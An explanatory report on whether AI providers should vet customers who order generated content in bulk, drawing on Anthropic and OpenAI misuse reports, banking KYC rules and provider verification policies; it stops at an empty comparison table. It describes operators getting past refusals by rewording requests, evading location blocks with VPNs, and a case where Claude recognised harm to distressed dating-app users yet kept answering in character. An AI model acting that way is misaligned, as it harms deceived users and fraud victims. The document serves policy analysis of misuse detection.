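# Vetting customers who order AI-generated content in bulk

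## Bulk synthetic content and the case for checking who buys it

A provider is a company that sells access to a generative AI model it hosts, directly or through a cloud platform. Some customers order text, images, audio or video by the thousand. Bulk generation means producing many items of content through one customer relationship, usually by program and with little human review of each item. Shops, translators and advertisers buy content this way, and so do fraudsters and propagandists. Because these orders pass through a provider's servers before the public sees any of the results, some researchers want providers to check bulk customers, monitor them, report them, or pay for damage the output causes.

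Most of these proposals borrow from banking. Know your customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify a customer, verify the identity, understand the purpose of the account and keep watching it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) traces the practice to efforts against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who each customer is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes that rule as a precedent for vetting people who want AI models with dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve attackers as well as legitimate users. Bulk content fits the precedent awkwardly, because any competent model can write a product blurb or a partisan news item and there is no special capability to guard. A checker would instead want to know who needs thousands of these items.

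### From the model to the reader

The simplest way to order content is through a chat account, where a person types requests into a browser. Larger orders usually go through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) described this exchange when the services on sale were mostly translation, speech and image recognition. The customer's program sends data, and the provider checks the account's credentials, runs the model, returns the result and bills for each call. A short script can work through a spreadsheet of ten thousand rows this way. Providers encourage bulk orders with discounts. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half price for large batches of requests that can wait, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same discount on most text models.

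Many businesses buy model access from Amazon, Google or Microsoft along with the rest of their computing. On platforms that the cloud company operates, such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company also invoices the customer. On others, Anthropic operates the service and Amazon only collects the money. Anthropic meters the usage and sends Amazon's marketplace an hourly quantity, which appears as a single line on the customer's Amazon bill. Resellers, authorised or not, also buy access and pass it on to their own customers, and some companies' apps send the user's words to another company's model in the background.

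Suppose a client hires a marketing agency to place an article. The agency uses a writing app, and the app company rents its model from the developer. The agency then puts the article on a website and posts the link on a social network.

The developer has the prompt, the draft and a time stamp, along with the app company's billing account and server address. It cannot identify the client unless somebody names it in the prompt. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of tracing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by calling a model), describes the same division, in which the vendor logs each call against an account while the operator controls the prompts, the tools and the surrounding infrastructure. If the app company rents the model through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company has a corporate customer and a bill. The app company has the agency's e-mail address, payment card and prompts,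 but may not know who the client is. The agency knows the client and the purpose. The reader sees the text and a byline. The social network can see which accounts post the link, whether they act together and how far it spreads, but not which model, if any, wrote the article.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators write that they may catch an operation while people are still building it, but that their visibility "ends once it's live". After that, they depend on public reporting and data from other companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same gap in European law, where developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have duties throughout the model's life but typically cannot see harms that arise from a particular use.

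Customer records can also misidentify who is using a model. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported Anthropic's finding that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Anthropic's model Claude and returned the answers as their own. Those users were not Anthropic's customers and did not know that Claude was answering them. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, no provider sees how they use it.

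### Ordinary bulk customers

Most reasons for buying content in bulk are ordinary. A software company wants its help pages in thirty languages. A retailer with forty thousand products needs a description of each for every country it sells in. Advertisers order a hundred versions of an advertisement to test which sells best, and game studios want lines for minor characters. AI developers also buy synthetic text to train or test other models. The same order for this text can be legitimate or not depending on the buyer, because the misuse Anthropic investigates includes distillation, the harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing one.

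Political campaigns have quickly become bulk customers. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending on the US elections of November 2026 was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent roughly $60,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed 90 percent of the ads. The $187 million covers promotion, and the campaigns probably paid far less to generate the ads.

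A campaign that advertises under its own name is an ordinary customer, although viewers may not learn how it made the ad. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos in one study carried no disclosure. Outsiders also struggle to count such ads. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers had found at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. The researchers identified the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visual signs of AI, and warned that the total was too low. A provider that knew which of its customers were campaigns could count its own share of these ads from its logs.

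### Why reading each item is not enough

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Farooq (2024) points out in *Content Warfare* that much of the text used in these operations is lawful and not visibly harmful, so it gets past moderation systems that sort items one at a time into categories such as graphic violence or sexual abuse.

In one of Anthropic's smaller cases, a single user had Claude write political posts about Kenya in batches of exactly 50, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same user ran an identical workflow for retail brands. Any one of those posts could have come from a relieved electricity customer, but the user was deceptively passing off each batch as spontaneous comments from many people. The user had revealed this by telling Claude to make the posts look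 like grassroots comment. A more careful operator could ask only for fifty short posts in different voices, which might leave little evidence of deception to find.

Fraud works the same way. A friendly opening message on a dating app is harmless by itself, but a gang can send it to a thousand strangers to defraud them. The harm depends on the customer, the purpose and the quantity, none of which can be seen in a single item. A provider knows how much each account orders, but it knows only as much about the customer as it has asked, and it mostly has to infer the purpose.

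### The cost of 8,913 articles

Before AI made text cheap to produce, the cost of paying writers deterred some buyers from ordering content in bulk. Little of that deterrent remains. A network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles, which comes to about 8.9 million words if each ran to about 1,000.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of 100 tokens to 75 words, so 1,000 words come to about 1,333 tokens. Anthropic's recent models split the same text into roughly 30 percent more tokens than its older ones; with OpenAI's rule as the baseline, that makes 1,733. The network often rewrote existing news stories, so assume also that each request contained a 1,000-word source article and 500 words of instructions. That adds 2,000 tokens of input, or 2,600 by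 Anthropic's newer count. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

- Output: 8,913 × 1,733 ≈ 15.45 million tokens, which cost $154.50.
- Input: 8,913 × 2,600 ≈ 23.17 million tokens, which cost $46.30.
- Total: about $201, or a little over two cents an article.

The same job on other models, at Anthropic's prices of November 2026 and OpenAI's of September 2026:

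| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Whole job | Whole job at batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $10 | $5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $18 | $9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $201 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $772 | $386 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $803 | $402 |

These are low estimates. Some models reason at length before they answer, and providers bill the hidden reasoning as output. If that reasoning were twice as long as each article, the Sonnet bill would rise to about $510. The network also published in about 20 languages, and token counts vary between languages. Web domains, hosting and fake accounts cost extra. Still, a freelance writer charging only $10 an article would have cost $89,130. Anthropic accepts credit cards for orders of a few hundred dollars, and the amount alone would not attract a salesperson's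 attention.

### Where the proposal came from

Javadi and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2020. They suggested that providers look for misuse in the transaction records they already keep for billing. A high rate of requests to a face-recognition service, for instance, might point to surveillance of a whole population. For text, though, a high rate may only mean that a translator is busy. Javadi and colleagues thought providers had reason to monitor use because of their reputations, their terms of service, and their profits from selling powerful tools at scale. They also recognized that providers might hesitate, because customers may not accept monitoring of commercially sensitive work and monitoring may increase a provider's legal exposure.

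Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to propaganda in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists organised by OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expected cheap text to attract more propagandists, favour firms that sell propaganda as a service, and make campaigns harder to discover, because investigators had often found them through copied and pasted wording. They identified four stages at which someone could intervene in an operation: building the model, getting access to it, distributing the content, and changing what people believe. For the access stage, they listed "stricter usage restrictions" by AI providers. They surveyed the options without endorsing them and said there was "no silver bullet".

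KYC entered AI policy as a check on AI developers. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run KYC checks on customers who develop advanced AI. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) asks what happens when the same duty applies to using a model instead of training one. A training customer is typically large, easy to identify and committed to one long job. API customers send many small requests, often written by software, and monitoring each query invades privacy far more than monitoring a training run. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds that fifteen use technology already in commercial operation. These fifteen are ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill.

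### Four duties

The word "vetting" covers four duties, and a law could impose any of them without the others.

Identifying a customer means establishing who they are, which for a company may mean finding the person who owns it. Monitoring means watching how much the customer generates and in what pattern. A provider can do some of this from billing records alone, while reading prompts and outputs reveals more but is more intrusive. Acting and reporting means suspending a customer and telling the authorities or another company. Anthropic already does this voluntarily, banning accounts and sharing its findings. Paying means compensating victims, or accepting a penalty, when the output is used for fraud or manipulation.

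The duties depend on one another. A provider that identifies its customers but never monitors them doesn't know how they use its service, and a working advertising agency would probably pass the identity check. If it monitors without identifying, a customer it bans can return under another name. Reports are of little use to the police if the name in them is false. The duties to monitor and to pay can even conflict, because a provider may prefer not to monitor if a court treats knowledge as a ground for liability.

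### Five answers

Universal checks would require every customer to prove their identity before generating anything, or at least before using an API. They would cover even the smallest orders, which matters because the text for a whole propaganda network can cost $201. They would also burden students, hobbyists and small shops, nearly all of whom are harmless.

A volume threshold would not reliably separate harmful orders from legitimate ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends threshold-based checks for customers of large-scale computing, where the worrying activity is itself enormous and expensive. Generating text in bulk takes comparatively little computing power and costs much less. A threshold low enough to catch an order for 8,913 articles would also catch a retailer ordering descriptions of forty thousand products, and a customer could avoid it by dividing an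 order among several accounts.

Others would tie the checks to risk. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that businesses verify the credentials of AI agents they deal with. It also sketches a lighter version that would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, much as banks already face stricter know-your-customer rules than coffee shops. For bulk content, cloned voices, election material or a customer who hides its location might trigger a check. Somebody has to choose these triggers, and the provider has to inspect the content to detect any that depend on it.

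If the law imposed liability without prescribing checks, it would set who pays after a fraud, and each provider would decide how much checking is worth the cost. A translation service and a voice-cloning service could then take different precautions without asking a regulator. But victims would have to trace their losses through the app, the reseller and the cloud company to one model, and a provider worried about liability might turn away customers it found hard to assess.

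The remaining answer puts the duties on the platforms that distribute the content. Goldstein and colleagues listed several measures platforms could take, including requiring proof that a real person is behind an account before it can post. A platform can act against a thousand fake accounts whichever model wrote their posts, even one that no provider hosts. People disagree about whether this makes platforms better placed to prevent the harm. Platforms usually act only after the content is in circulation. They also cannot easily tell that a campaign uses a language model unless, as Goldstein and colleagues noted, the model's developer helps to trace the text.

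## What providers have found their bulk customers doing

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on customers they have banned and what those customers were producing. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations and a network of deceptive dating apps. OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, deals mainly with scams and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, describes the promotion of a self-styled research institute.

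Both companies grade influence operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spread. Category One content stays in one community on one platform. Category Two content appears on several platforms but does not reach outsiders. Category Three content spreads across several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content has been carried by mainstream media. Categories Five and Six cover still greater exposure, and none of the cases below reached them.

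The first five rows of this table come from Anthropic and the other five from OpenAI.

| Customer | What it made or ran | Accounts with the provider | How the provider found it | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites; 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | 1 | Investigation | Category Two; little engagement |
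| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm | A Malaysian election platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 1 | Internal detection | Category Two |
| One operator in Gaibandha, Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts | 29 | Investigation | Category Three; no sign of a wider audience |
| A Kenyan marketer | Posts in batches of exactly 50; no total | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Category One |
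| A dating-app studio in China | About 2.36 million messages from over 4,700 AI personas in two weeks | Many; no number | No explanation | At least 25,000 people |
| "Date Bait", a scam probably based in Cambodia | Advertisements, chatbot replies and translations; no total | Several ChatGPT accounts and 1 API customer | No explanation | Hundreds of targets at a time, on the scammers' own figures |
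| "Fish Food", a content farm with links to Russia | Posts and batches of comments; no total | Several ChatGPT accounts | No explanation | Top of Category Three |
| "Data Center Bandwagon", probably a private Chinese technology company | Comments and images about electricity prices; no total | Several ChatGPT accounts | No explanation | Little engagement; no separate rating |
| "Tech and Tariffs", probably from China | Comments and cartoons about US policy; no total | Several ChatGPT accounts | No explanation | Category One |
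| Promoters of the International Burke Institute, in Russia | Posts and replies on five platforms; no total | Several ChatGPT accounts | Investigation of AI-generated posts | Lower end of Category Three |

Only three rows have a total for the content itself. In the others, the evidence of bulk ordering is how the customer worked, such as asking for fifty posts at a time, or how many fake accounts they had ready.

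### Firms with clients

Anthropic's investigators tied about 70 apparently unrelated newsrooms to one Claude account because LKM had registered their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites together. Each request to Claude specified the page format, an exact number of characters and three or four internal links, so software could publish the answer automatically. The articles carried the names of invented reporters. The network also rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

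Anthropic concludes from these reversals that LKM worked for whoever was paying. That seems likely, but Anthropic could not identify any of the clients. Its best lead is the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, on which the network typically supported the Congolese government. Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, but the 318 articles it counts are under 4 percent of the total. The fake accounts are stronger evidence, because most followers of the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had ties to Congo, and the Congolese page became the most shared in the operation. Anthropic also found that LKM had designed the articles to rank higher in search results, which an agency might do for advertising income regardless of the politics.

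BBS sold a finished product. According to Anthropic, its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for managing the fake accounts. They also loaded census data and millions of voter records into a system for targeting voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies on race, religion and royalty. They could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and in one request they asked for a million on the prime minister's account. Claude refused some of the work, including a dossier of invented allegations that it identified as political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building. They also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they won it.

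Much of what BBS bought from Anthropic was code. Once the dashboards existed, BBS could presumably use them to manage likes, views and logins without sending each action through Claude, so its usage record would understate the size of the operation.

OpenAI's cases also involve paid work. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and posted comments and pictures that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they were probably the social media team of a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company.

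"Fish Food" had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Its main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including a bilingual news site about Africa and a network of accounts to amplify posts. The user also drafted proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000, according to OpenAI. By comparison, generating LKM's articles might have cost a couple of hundred dollars.

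With an identity check, Anthropic would have found real companies behind LKM and BBS. It might have learned less about the operator in Bangladesh, who worked alone and promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Each run of this operator's program, fake_news_3.py, requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. Anthropic's minimum totals for all three correspond to exactly 100 runs. Spread evenly over 29 accounts, that is three or four runs per account, which would hardly look like bulk ordering. The operator turned the results into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy and used a second program to schedule them on YouTube a month ahead.

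A Kenyan marketer, whom Anthropic has not identified, often gave Claude topics and draft tweets and asked it to make them sound human. The batches praised the energy minister and claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. For retail brands, the same template put a link in every fifth post.

### Several models in one operation

The dating-app studio divided its work among several companies' models. It built more than 20 apps with Claude's help and advertised them as fully human. Users swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were Claude personas, and bought coins to keep matching and messaging. Gig workers supplied the rest. They took video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do, and this persuaded users that the apps were real. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the workers to tap,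 scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

The messages come to about two a second, day and night, and at most 94 per recipient. Anthropic reports that the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and that neither the charging nor the deception could be seen in any single exchange. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm while reasoning but still answered in character.

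Other customers combined models because no single one did everything they wanted. The Bangladeshi operator needed pictures, which Claude does not make, so the 1,500 image prompts probably went to another company's model. In the campaign that OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user probably based in Russia wrote articles about African politics with ChatGPT and asked it for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI had already reported in October 2025, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it was increasingly banning people who used several models.

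Customers also go elsewhere when a model refuses. In October 2025, a person with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. OpenAI then found matching posts online, almost none of which had an audience. The user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own machines.

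Google has published less about individual customers. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other material with AI. Influence operators had used Gemini for research, writing and translation, but Google had not found any of that output in circulation and saw no breakthrough in their capabilities. The report doesn't give the volume of output or the number of accounts, so its cases cannot go into the table. Because many operations use several companies' models, a figure from one provider may cover only part of what a customer generated.

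### Who saw the content

Most of the propaganda had a small audience. LKM's articles drew little visible engagement, and the Kenyan posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. OpenAI found that most of the posts in "Tech and Tariffs" received little or no response. The Burke Institute campaign did somewhat better. Its posts typically had few views, but the Telegram channels connected with it generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each. OpenAI treats the institute itself as the more important finding, because the operators had built a credible-looking source they could keep citing. Its website listed famous academics as experts, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copied from work published elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the website's articles but did not write any of the articles.

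The ratings measure where content spread, and only indirectly how many people saw it. OpenAI put "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets had apparently run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions. "Fish Food" was rated Category Three, even though one of its tweets passed 150,000 views. The companies may also apply the categories differently. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operator a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, while OpenAI, which gave the Burke Institute a Three, noted some signs of a genuine audience.

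Content carried by state broadcasters was the main exception to the small audiences. A Russian-speaking customer in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The research project All Eyes on Wagner had traced the station's creation and funding to the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation. The operators also got their stories onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian state-media training programme in return for airtime. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, the highest rating it gave any of the nine operations.

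Anthropic also banned four accounts whose users were producing content for Russian state media. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles for Sputnik and the news agency RIA Novosti. An employee of another outlet had Claude write tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts for live television, and Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these texts went on air. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' output came through Claude, and it did not rate the case.

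In these cases, the audience existed before the customer used Claude. A caption of a few words on an international news channel can reach more people than thousands of articles on new websites, and it costs almost nothing to generate. The quantity a customer orders is therefore a poor guide to how many people will see the result, and it can also be a poor guide to influence. In one operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the customer ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but also wrote short testimony for two named people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council, which could have more influence than all the accounts' posts.

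Fraud is different because a scammer needs only a few people to respond. The dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, who were talking directly to the product. Anthropic does not report how much those people spent.

"Date Bait" found its victims through paid advertisements for a dating and escort service, aimed at Indonesian men with an interest in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram. There, scammers and automated replies persuaded them to join a fake dating platform and pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. The scammers then invented a large final fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim. The gang also used ChatGPT for office work, including translation between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. OpenAI believes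 that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, so losses from fraud may be large even though propaganda has reached only small audiences.

### Why posts from one batch did so differently

The best evidence on what determines how many people see a post comes from a single prompt. The main user in "Fish Food" asked ChatGPT for a batch of seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Views ranged from 57 for a tweet from an account with 827 followers to over 150,000 for one from an account with more than 600,000. Since one model had written all the tweets together, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

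The larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one but received more than 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts don't explain the whole difference. Readers may have shared the post, or X may have recommended it more widely. The six tweets also differed in wording, so this was not a controlled experiment, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Propagandists can write for accounts that already have followers, and scammers can pay for advertising, as in "Date Bait". LKM had neither advantage. Its sites were new, and most of its fake commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025. A provider may not know whether the accounts that will post the text already have followers. Even after finding exact matches, OpenAI could not establish how the "Fish Food" comments got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted them.

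### How the providers found them

Anthropic explains how it found each of the nine influence operations it reports. Tips led it to two of them. All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to the radio operation, and OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform led it to the Kenyan marketer. Anthropic says it found five others through its investigations and the remaining two, BBS and the Russian state-media accounts, through "internal detections", which presumably means automated systems that flag suspicious use. The division is rough, because an investigation may start from an automated alert.

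OpenAI says less about how it first noticed these customers. "No Bell" began with a lead from Meta, which removed the Facebook pages involved. The Burke Institute case grew out of an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. For "Date Bait", "Fish Food" and the two Chinese groups, OpenAI describes the customers and the bans but doesn't explain what first drew its attention.

Neither company credits a check at sign-up with exposing any of these customers. Such checks may still be useful, since a person who fails one never becomes a case to write about. But Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and three groups of Iranian propagandists got past its controls by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and foreign phone numbers to register and verify their accounts. They then repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude.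 One "Date Bait" user who wanted tax advice told ChatGPT that their occupation was "scammer". A provider could find these disclosures only by examining what the users wrote after signing up.

On September 11, 2025, LKM's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anyone following several of the sites could have noticed this. Anthropic's investigators could combine such public evidence with the account's prompts.

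Judging by the dates, some of the bans came late. Anthropic says that it disrupted LKM's operation early, before it could build an audience. But the sites were publishing by September 11, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onward, so LKM kept its access for at least eleven weeks after that burst of articles. The former Sputnik editor spread false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 28 election and, by the same reckoning, kept access to Claude for at least two months after it. A provider can still stop an operation before it builds an audience, even after it has published thousands of items, but the delay can be too long when the target is an election.

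### How far to trust the reports

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are not typical misuse and that it selected the most notable and novel activity. It publishes the cases without saying how many bulk customers it has, or how many it investigated and cleared, so nobody can work out from them what share of bulk customers are dishonest, or how many honest ones a similar search would disrupt.

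Selection also affects the evidence on reach. The reports would miss an operation that found a large audience without being noticed, so the known cases may be less effective than operations as a whole. Some of the known cases might also have grown if the providers had not banned them. The low ratings suggest that propagandists have achieved only modest results with these models so far, but they don't show how much of that is due to the bans.

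Evidence of what happened after publication can be uncertain. In its overview, Anthropic writes that testimony ghost-written with Claude was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In its detailed account of the same operation, however, the company says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The detailed account is more cautious and so safer to rely on.

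Some numbers come from the offenders. BBS's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one Malaysian official, which Anthropic could not verify. A company selling an election platform has reason to exaggerate what it can do. The estimate that "Date Bait" was making thousands of dollars a day comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, as OpenAI acknowledges. Staff who report their "kill" values to a supervisor may also inflate them. View counts on social networks are doubtful too, because these businesses also sell artificial views.

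Providers also have interests in what they report. OpenAI's June report concerns Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, and OpenAI depends on building more of them. A related network on X had also attacked OpenAI directly with false claims about stolen user data. OpenAI does say that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and that the campaign did not appear to shift opinion. The posts may well have been deceptive, as OpenAI concludes, but that has no bearing on whether data centres raise electricity bills.

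Outsiders can check part of this work. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's domains and X accounts and offers the full list separately, so other researchers can examine the sites. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the radio operation. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about "False Witness", a Cambodian scam in which fake law firms offered to recover money for victims of earlier fraud. Only the providers have the prompts and account records, so the public has to rely on the companies' descriptions of them.

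## Checking who the customer is

When a small company opens a bank account, the bank has to verify the director's passport, find out who owns the company, check the owners against sanctions lists and ask what the account is for. AI providers have adopted the passport check and some of the company paperwork, but they ask much less about owners and purpose. This is a serious gap for bulk content, because several customers that Anthropic and OpenAI banned were real businesses.

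### What a bank asks

Most countries base their banking rules on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that member countries write FATF's 40 recommendations into their own laws.

When a translation agency applies for an account at an American bank, the bank collects the agency's name, address and tax number. It would also need a date of birth from an individual. The bank then verifies these details against documents, such as a certificate of incorporation, or outside records, such as a company register. US banks may finish the verification within a reasonable time after opening the account.

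Companies are harder to verify than people. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, points out that a national registration number is unique only within its own country. Just over three million organisations hold a Legal Entity Identifier, the nearest thing to a global number. Moody's Orbis database tracks more than 625 million companies, so at most about one in 200 has one.

Next the bank looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the agency. Under the US Customer Due Diligence Rule, it must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the agency, plus one person who runs it. A new EU regulation that applies from July 2027 also sets the threshold at 25 percent, and allows a lower threshold for riskier kinds of company.

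The American rule on how often banks must collect ownership details may soon change. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a November proposal to revise it from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces these rules. Banks rely heavily on what customers tell them about ownership, because the government gives them limited help in checking it. Egan and Heim, writing in 2023, expected companies registered in the US to start reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

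The bank compares the names it has collected with sanctions lists. The US Treasury also treats a company as sanctioned if listed parties together own at least half of it, and the research firm Kharon notes that indirect stakes count towards the total. A bank that collects only the names required by the 25 percent rule can miss such a company. If three sanctioned people each owned 20 percent of the agency, it would count as sanctioned, but none of them would own enough for the bank to have to ask for their names.

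FATF also expects the bank to understand what the account is for. The agency might say it expects forty payments a month from European publishers and will pay freelancers in six countries. The bank uses this answer, along with the line of business and the countries involved, to rate the customer's risk. It also keeps the answer to compare with later transactions, so a $2 million transfer from a mining company would need explaining.

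Banks apply deeper checks, called enhanced due diligence, to customers they rate as high-risk. They may ask where the owners' money came from, require a senior manager's approval and review the account more often. FATF calls for these checks on customers from countries it lists as high-risk, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

None of this depends on how much money the customer moves. FATF's main threshold, $15,000, applies to one-off transactions by people who have no account, and the new EU regulation lowers the equivalent figure to €10,000. American banks must keep identifying details for transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN proposed in 2020 to cut that threshold to $250 for transfers across the US border, but it withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

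Nearly all customers of AI providers have accounts, so a faithful copy of the banking rules would cover even someone who spends $5 on an API. That would be much closer to checking every customer than to checking only those who order above a set volume.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programs. Some of these require business verification, some identity verification, and some both. Advertisers, for instance, currently need only business verification.

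OpenAI's business check resembles a bank's. An organisation gives its legal name and address, official documents and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number. It may also have to show that the person applying is authorised to act for it. OpenAI tells applicants to have ready accurate information about their activities or intended use of its services. It may then consult business registers or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", which presumably includes sanctions lists.

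OpenAI's identity check requires a person to photograph a physical government ID and may also require a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify more. This limit makes it harder for one operator to run many verified accounts, but it could also inconvenience a freelance developer who manages accounts for two clients.

When a customer fails verification, OpenAI withholds only the additional product and leaves their existing access in place, whereas a bank that cannot identify a customer may have to refuse or close the account. Fake news articles and flirtatious messages do not require the newest model, so someone who wants cheap text in bulk may never have a reason to apply for verification.

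Anthropic describes its triggers for identity verification in general terms. *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify themselves to reach certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic has listed creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason for banning people after verification.

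An outside company, Persona, runs these checks. Individuals show a government ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number, and the person applying also shows an ID.

Anthropic's identity checks started with consumers. When the company revised its policy in June 2026, the requirement did not extend to Team, Enterprise or API customers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) also described it as applying to certain consumer uses. The policy therefore left out API customers, who are best equipped to order content by the thousand. Anthropic now has a procedure for organisations, but it is unclear how many go through it. ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that the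 company had not disclosed what percentage of users would face the check.

Without identity records, a provider cannot block only its foreign users. In the same month, the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within about a week of their release. Techzine reports that Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

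Ownership is a weak point too. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have excluded organisations that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. But Anthropic does not list owners among the details an organisation must supply for verification. It may be able to look up the owners with the organisation's registration number, at least in countries whose registers publish them.

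| | US bank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
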